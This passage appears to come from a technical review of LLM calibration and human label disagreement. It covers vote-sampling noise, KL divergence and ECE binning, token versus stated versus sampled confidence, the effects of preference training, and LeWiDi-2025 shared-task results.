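Even when the spread of votes is the right target, researchers see only a sample of the votes. The table shows what happens when annotators vote independently on an item whose true split is 60/40.

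| Votes | Typical error in the share | Range covering at least 95% of panels | Chance that the 40% answer wins | Mean KL divergence of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28 points | 0–100% | 35% | 0.215 |
| 10 | 15 points | 30–90% | 17% | 0.053 |
| 100 | 5 points | 50–69% | 2% | 0.005 |

If 60% of people would choose one answer and 40% the other, a perfect model outputs 0.60 and 0.40, but three votes cannot split that way. If all three go to the more popular answer, which happens 22% of the time, the model's KL divergence is log(1/0.60), or 0.51. If all three go to the other answer, it is log(1/0.40), or 0.92. KL divergence is never negative, so these errors cannot cancel across items.

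For K classes and n votes, the mean KL divergence from noise is roughly (K − 1)/(2n), provided each class can expect at least a few votes. The noise adds the same amount to every model's expected score:

expected KL from the sampled votes = KL from the true distribution + noise

Comparing models on the same votes is therefore fair on average, but comparing scores across datasets is not. On the 60/40 item, a model that always outputs 50/50 has a true KL divergence of 0.020, so it would average about 0.025 when scored against 100 votes. The perfect model would average 0.215 against three votes, which looks far worse.

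### How many votes are enough

Noise matters less in training, where errors on individual items partly average out. Kohli concludes from the ChaosNLI results given earlier that KL divergence levels off at about ten votes per training item, while entropy correlation needs 20 to 50 votes.

These thresholds are approximate because Kohli tested only 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 votes, with five random starts for the model. Three of the five starts needed ten votes to get more than 90% of the improvement in KL divergence that 100 votes gave, and the other two needed 20. To get the same share of the improvement in entropy correlation, two starts needed 20 votes and three needed 50. The pattern was the same for a larger model, RoBERTa-large, where ten votes gave 93% of the improvement in KL divergence and 61% of that in entropy correlation.

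Adding a small constant to each class's vote count can partly make up for having few votes. Adding a third of a vote to each of three classes turns a 3–0–0 result into 83%, 8% and 8% instead of 100%, 0% and 0%. With this method and ten votes per item, Kohli's model had a KL divergence of 0.137, almost the same as its 0.136 with 100 votes. Its entropy correlation was still lower, at 0.617 compared with 0.640.

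The number of annotators needed is different for other tasks. Aroyo and Welty found that the overall distribution of votes across medical relations stabilised at about 15 workers per sentence. They added up votes over many sentences, so the distribution for a single sentence would need more workers to stabilise. Pavlovic and colleagues improved calibration with about six annotators per digit image, but each annotator gave ten answers, and digits are simpler than sentences.

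None of these studies shows how to divide a fixed budget between more items and more votes per item. Kohli kept the items the same throughout.

Measuring how close a model is to the true distribution takes more votes per test item than per training item. With three classes and ten votes per test item, noise in the votes alone would give a perfect model a KL divergence of about 0.10 on disputed items. That is not far below 0.136, the score of Kohli's model trained on vote shares when it was tested against 100 votes per item.

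## Calibration and human agreement in large language models

A digit classifier outputs one probability per class. A large language model writes text, one token at a time, so researchers have to decide what counts as its confidence in an answer. They mostly use one of three methods:

- They read the probabilities of the answer's tokens. For multiple-choice questions, Sahoo takes the raw scores of the tokens A, B, C and D and applies softmax to those four.
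- They ask the model to state its confidence, either as a number or in words such as "probably".
- They ask the same question many times and count how often each answer comes up.

*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) also tested a variant of the token method, which adds "True/false" after the model's answer and reads the probability of the token "True".

### One question, three confidences

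Suppose a model reasons step by step about a four-option question and then gives a letter. In ten runs, the reasoning leads to B seven times and to C three times. The reasoning has already reached an answer before the model writes the letter, so the letter's token has a probability of 0.99. When prompted for its confidence, the model writes 90. Its confidence in B is therefore 0.99 if measured by token probability, 0.90 by its stated confidence, or 0.70 by the share of runs that answer B.

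Token probabilities and repeated samples differ here because of the reasoning. If r stands for one line of reasoning,

P(B | question) = Σ_r P(r | question) × P(B | question, r)

When a model reasons before answering, repeated sampling estimates the probability of each answer averaged over the reasoning the model might produce, while the token probability from one run gives the answer's probability after only one instance of that reasoning. If the model gives a letter immediately, there is no reasoning to average over, and sampling at temperature 1 estimates the token probability.

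If the same thing happens on 100 questions and the model's most common answer is correct on 75 of them, its ECE is 0.24 when computed from token probabilities, 0.15 from stated confidence and 0.05 from repeated samples.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found differences of this size in real models. The researchers tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 difficult multiple-choice questions, and calculated ECE with ten bins. Each response contained a short explanation, an answer and a stated confidence from 0 to 100. A second language model rated how certain the wording sounded. For the Qwen3 family, they also drew ten more responses per question and calculated the share that agreed with the original answer.

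| Model | Accuracy | ECE: token probabilities | ECE: stated number | ECE: wording | ECE: repeated samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 0.074 | 0.176 | 0.166 | – |
| Grok 3 | 77.4% | 0.164 | 0.081 | 0.097 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.6% | – | 0.055 | 0.094 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.7% | 0.363 | 0.320 | 0.299 | 0.226 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.7% | 0.149 | 0.228 | 0.218 | 0.082 |

GPT-4.1 is better calibrated than Grok 3 when confidence is measured by token probabilities, but worse when it is measured by stated confidence. Of the three methods that need only one response, wording had the lowest ECE on average over the 80 models. Repeated sampling had a lower ECE still on every Qwen3 model, but it takes eleven responses per question.

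The token scores in this study cover the whole response, including the explanation. The formula is

confidence = exp((1/n) Σ_i log p_i)

where p_i is the probability of token i and n is the number of tokens. If a 100-token response has a probability of 0.5 for the letter and 0.99 for every other token, the confidence is 0.98. The model's doubt about the answer almost disappears, so these scores aren't comparable with Sahoo's, which use only the letters. The team also had to drop 17% of responses on average because they did not follow the required format.

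### Confidence in round numbers

Stated confidences tend to cluster on a few values. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) found that nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's confidences were close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. The benchmark's prompt may have encouraged this, since it explains what 25, 50 and 100 mean and gives 75 as an example.

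When many confidence scores fall on the edge between two bins, ECE depends on which bin includes that edge. Suppose a model answers 300 questions, 100 each at 90%, 95% and 100% confidence, and gets 95, 85 and 90 of them right. With ten equal-width bins that include their upper edges, the answers at 90% have their own bin and the ECE is 0.083. If the bins include their lower edges instead, all 300 answers share the top bin. The underconfidence at 90% then cancels part of the overconfidence at 95% and 100%, and the ECE falls to 0.05.

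Equal-mass bins have a different problem, because no bin edge can separate identical values. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o Mini's raw confidence was exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions. Dividing these scores into ten equal-mass bins would put four of the nine cut points at 1.0. Grouping identical confidences, as is done for weather forecasters, avoids both problems when a model uses only a few values.

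### The effect of preference training

Developers usually train a base model to predict the next token in a large body of text, then train it further, often on people's preferences between responses. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) are usually cited for the finding that preference training makes token probabilities less well calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that asking a preference-trained model to state its confidence as a number, or to offer several guesses with probabilities, can give better calibration than its token probabilities.

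Calibration could still improve from one generation of models to the next. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on US medical exam questions. When the models gave their answer a probability of about 0.96, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time and GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, propose an explanation for the effect of preference training on calibration. Base models minimise cross-entropy, a proper scoring rule. If a base model gave 70% of its probability to answers that were right only 60% of the time, it could lower its loss by making those answers slightly less likely. Training should make this easy improvement, provided the model can tell from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. Preference training does not minimise a proper scoring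 rule for the correct answer, so it does not push the model towards calibration.

They tested this in more than 650 experiments on models from several families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions were open-ended and covered mathematics and general knowledge. For each question they drew 50 responses, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence. They measured calibration with SmoothECE.

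Nearly all the base models, even the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many of the models with further training were overconfident. In one comparison of three related 7-billion-parameter models, the base model and a version trained on example responses were both better calibrated than a version that also had preference training.

Step-by-step reasoning disrupted calibration on mathematics even in base models, which became underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but it made up well under 100% of them. For the same reason, the oracle that copies human votes looks underconfident against majority labels.

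#### Evidence that points the other way

Tao, Dong and colleagues found the opposite for Qwen3. The versions with further training, including preference training, had lower ECE than the base versions whether confidence was measured by token probabilities, stated numbers or wording. Differences in method could explain the conflicting results. Nakkiran and colleagues put five worked examples in every prompt and measured the spread of final answers. Tao, Dong and colleagues required a strict format, which base models are not trained to follow, and their token scores covered the explanation as well as the answer.

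Sahoo tried to worsen calibration by rewarding Qwen3-8B for agreeing with wrong answers and for sounding certain. ECE on 1,000 MMLU questions rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, which could easily be chance. The training was short, and before it began, the model corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts. Sahoo describes the starting model both as raw pretrained weights and as instruction-tuned, so the experiment is weak evidence about preference training in general.

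Preference training can therefore worsen calibration, but its effect depends on the model, the training method and the way researchers measure confidence.

### Measurements from 2026

ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models for an answer and a confidence on 200 private four-option questions. A quarter of the questions tested spatial reasoning, a quarter precise arithmetic and a quarter the recall of exact words from books. The rest were unknowable without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model answered every question three times. One volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, answered them once.

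| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| Volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 |

The paper concludes that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The evidence is thin because Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview have the same Brier score to three decimal places and their ECEs differ only slightly. With 200 questions and ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model with a similar Brier score could have an ECE of up to about 0.056 from noise alone. Flash-Lite, which belongs to a newer generation than Gemini 2.5 Pro, has an ECE far too high for noise to explain.

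On the unknowable questions, the best models stated about 25% confidence, as expected for a blind guess, but they were right much more often than that. They may have picked up on patterns in how the author chose the wrong options.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (November 2026) gave 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra and compared its probabilities with its results. The probabilities were numerically miscalibrated but directionally correct. The team warns that the campaign was exploratory and had no fixed budget of attempts, so its results don't establish a success rate to calibrate against.

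### Which method comes closest to human votes?

All the measurements so far use questions with one correct answer. One can also ask a model directly what share of annotators would choose each label, which is different from asking how likely its own answer is to be right.

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared shares stated by the model with shares estimated from repeated samples. They used five two-class tasks covering hate speech, three kinds of emotion in online posts, and preferences between chatbot responses. The models had 8 to 70 billion parameters, and the prompts included the original annotation guidelines. The team made 120 comparisons in which only the method changed.

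| Measure | Comparisons won by the stated share |
|---|---|
| Correlation between predicted and actual vote variance | 95% |
| Average distance from the vote share, random items | 92.5% |
| Average distance from the vote share, disputed items | 98.3% |
| F1 score for the majority label | 28.3% |

The variance of a two-class vote is p(1 − p), where p is the share of "yes" votes, so the first measure tests much the same thing as entropy correlation. The distance is the total variation distance. F1 measures accuracy by balancing missed positives against false positives.

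The shares that models stated were clearly closer to the human vote shares than those estimated from repeated samples, while repeated samples were better at predicting the majority label. However, the two methods used different prompts. The prompt for repeated samples asked for the most likely human label, so a model that correctly predicted a 60/40 split would give the 60% label every time, and its samples would show no disagreement. The team also drew only ten samples, at a temperature of 0.6 or 0.7. For a one-token answer, a temperature of 0.7 turns a 70/30 split into about 77/23. The results are good evidence for asking about shares directly, but they don't show that sampling itself fails to capture the disagreement a model can predict.

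#### The effect of reasoning

Ni and colleagues also compared preference-trained models with related models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. On disputed items, the models trained on checkable problems came closer to annotators' votes in only 18% of 50 comparisons. Asking the preference-trained models to reason step by step usually helped, so reasoning itself was not the cause. In 40 cases the team read where DeepSeek-R1 differed from its preference-trained relative, R1 usually answered as if all annotators would apply the guidelines in the same way.

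The team selected disputed items on which the minority had between a third and half of the votes, so a model that always answered "50%" would be off by at most 0.167. On three of the five tasks, even the best prompted model was off by more than that, with distances of 0.170 for hate speech, 0.178 for positive emotion and 0.180 for chatbot preferences. A smaller distance on these items may therefore show only that a model predicts near-even splits more often.

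Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested seven open reasoning models on ChaosNLI. They compared each model's token probabilities for the answer options, before and after it reasoned, with the 100 human votes on each item. Reasoning brought the probabilities closer to the votes in 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset. On the MultiNLI part, this happened for four models even though their accuracy fell.

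The improvements were small. After reasoning, the Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.115 to 0.127 on the SNLI part and 0.072 to 0.083 on the MultiNLI part. A model that gives every class the same probability would have an average divergence of at least 0.147 and 0.091, respectively, which are the squares of the distances Nie and colleagues found for such a model. If both studies used natural logarithms, the reasoning models were only slightly closer to the votes than this baseline.

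Chen and colleagues then gave each model the reasoning that another model had written. On the MultiNLI part, the source of the reasoning explained over 99% of the variation in accuracy but only 9% of the variation in distance from the votes. Most of the remaining variation in distance depended on which model read the reasoning. A written argument usually ends with a single conclusion, which determines the top answer but gives little information about how to divide the remaining probability.

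### The 2025 shared task

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third Learning with Disagreements shared task, in which teams test their systems on the same data. Fifteen teams submitted predictions. One part was to predict the distribution of votes on each item, and the other was to predict how each annotator would label it.

The irony data have about five votes per item, and the inference data are 500 MultiNLI pairs with labels from four annotators. For both datasets, the organisers used Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and actual shares. The sarcasm and paraphrase data have rating scales, so they used Wasserstein distance, which multiplies each misplaced share by the number of steps it has to move. Lower values are better on both measures.

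| System | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL, a fine-tuned language model with examples in the prompt | 0.746 | 0.422 | 1.200 | 0.449 |
| DeMeVa, a language model with examples in the prompt | 0.792 | 0.469 | 1.120 | 0.382 |
| twinhter, a smaller BERT-based model | 0.835 | 0.447 | 0.983 | 0.233 |
| Most frequent distribution in the training data | 1.170 | 0.518 | 3.231 | 0.595 |

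Opt-ICL came first overall, but twinhter had the best scores on the two smallest datasets. All three systems predicted each annotator's label and then combined the predictions into a distribution. This requires earlier labels from the same people. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the task doesn't show how well the systems would predict labels from a new group of annotators.

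Another team used repeated samples as a clue to disagreement, rather than treating their frequencies as the vote shares. It generated 128 explanations per item, grouped those that agreed in meaning, and measured the entropy of the groups. A further model combined this entropy with the text to predict the votes. The team tied for first place on inference, with a distance of 0.308.

The organisers had replaced cross-entropy, which they considered counterintuitive, with Manhattan distance. But Manhattan distance, which for two classes is twice the total variation distance, can favour overly certain predictions when each item has only a few votes. The noise is also large. Opt-ICL's score on irony means an average error of 21 percentage points, while even a perfect model would be off by about 17 points on average on an item that splits 60/40 if five people voted.

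### Were the same models calibrated?

None of these three studies measured ECE. Chen and colleagues list it as future work, and Ni and colleagues argue that calibration and predicting disagreement are separate abilities.

DeepSeek's models allow a rough comparison across studies. Tao, Dong and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's stated confidence was better calibrated than that of DeepSeek's general chat model on MMLU-Pro, where the questions have known answers (ECE of 0.055 versus 0.112). In the study by Ni and colleagues, R1 and the smaller models derived from it did worse on disputed items than their preference-trained counterparts. These results fit the view that calibration and agreement with human label distributions are separate abilities, but the studies used different tasks and prompts, and the second result combines five model sizes.

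### Models as annotators and judges

Developers increasingly use language models to label harmful text and to judge which of two responses is better. Some of these tasks involve questions with a right answer, such as whether a response gives the correct dose of a medicine, and ECE can measure how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy against checked answers. Other questions, such as whether a comment is hateful or which of two accurate responses is more helpful, have answers that depend partly on who is asked.

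The best prompted models in Ni and colleagues' study were much better at predicting the majority's view than at finding disputed items. The table compares them with DeBERTa, a much smaller model that the team trained on thousands of human vote shares. The columns for prompted models show the best result on each measure, so results for different measures may come from different models.

| Task | F1, prompted | F1, DeBERTa | Variance correlation, prompted | Variance correlation, DeBERTa |
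|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preferences | 0.741 | 0.578 | 0.230 | 0.020 |
| Hate speech | 0.553 | 0.495 | 0.461 | 0.554 |

Training on human votes was better for finding disputed comments in hate speech data, but neither approach worked well for chatbot preferences. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.230 with how much people disagreed, so they accounted for only about 5% of the variation in disagreement.

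This matters when a team lets a model label most of its data and sends uncertain items to people. If the team uses agreement between repeated samples as the model's confidence, a pair of responses that splits people 60/40 can get the majority's label ten times out of ten. Majority-label ECE then counts the full confidence as correct, and no person reviews the pair. A reward model trained on such labels would learn that one response is clearly better, although 40% of people preferred the other.

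Asking the judge what share of people would prefer each response is more likely to show how opinion is split, but a team would have to check the predicted shares against real votes from the people whose opinions it wants to represent. The same change to a prompt can also have opposite effects on different data. When Ni and colleagues added five labelled examples, predictions moved closer to the votes in 80% of comparisons on random hate speech items, but further away in every comparison on chatbot preferences.
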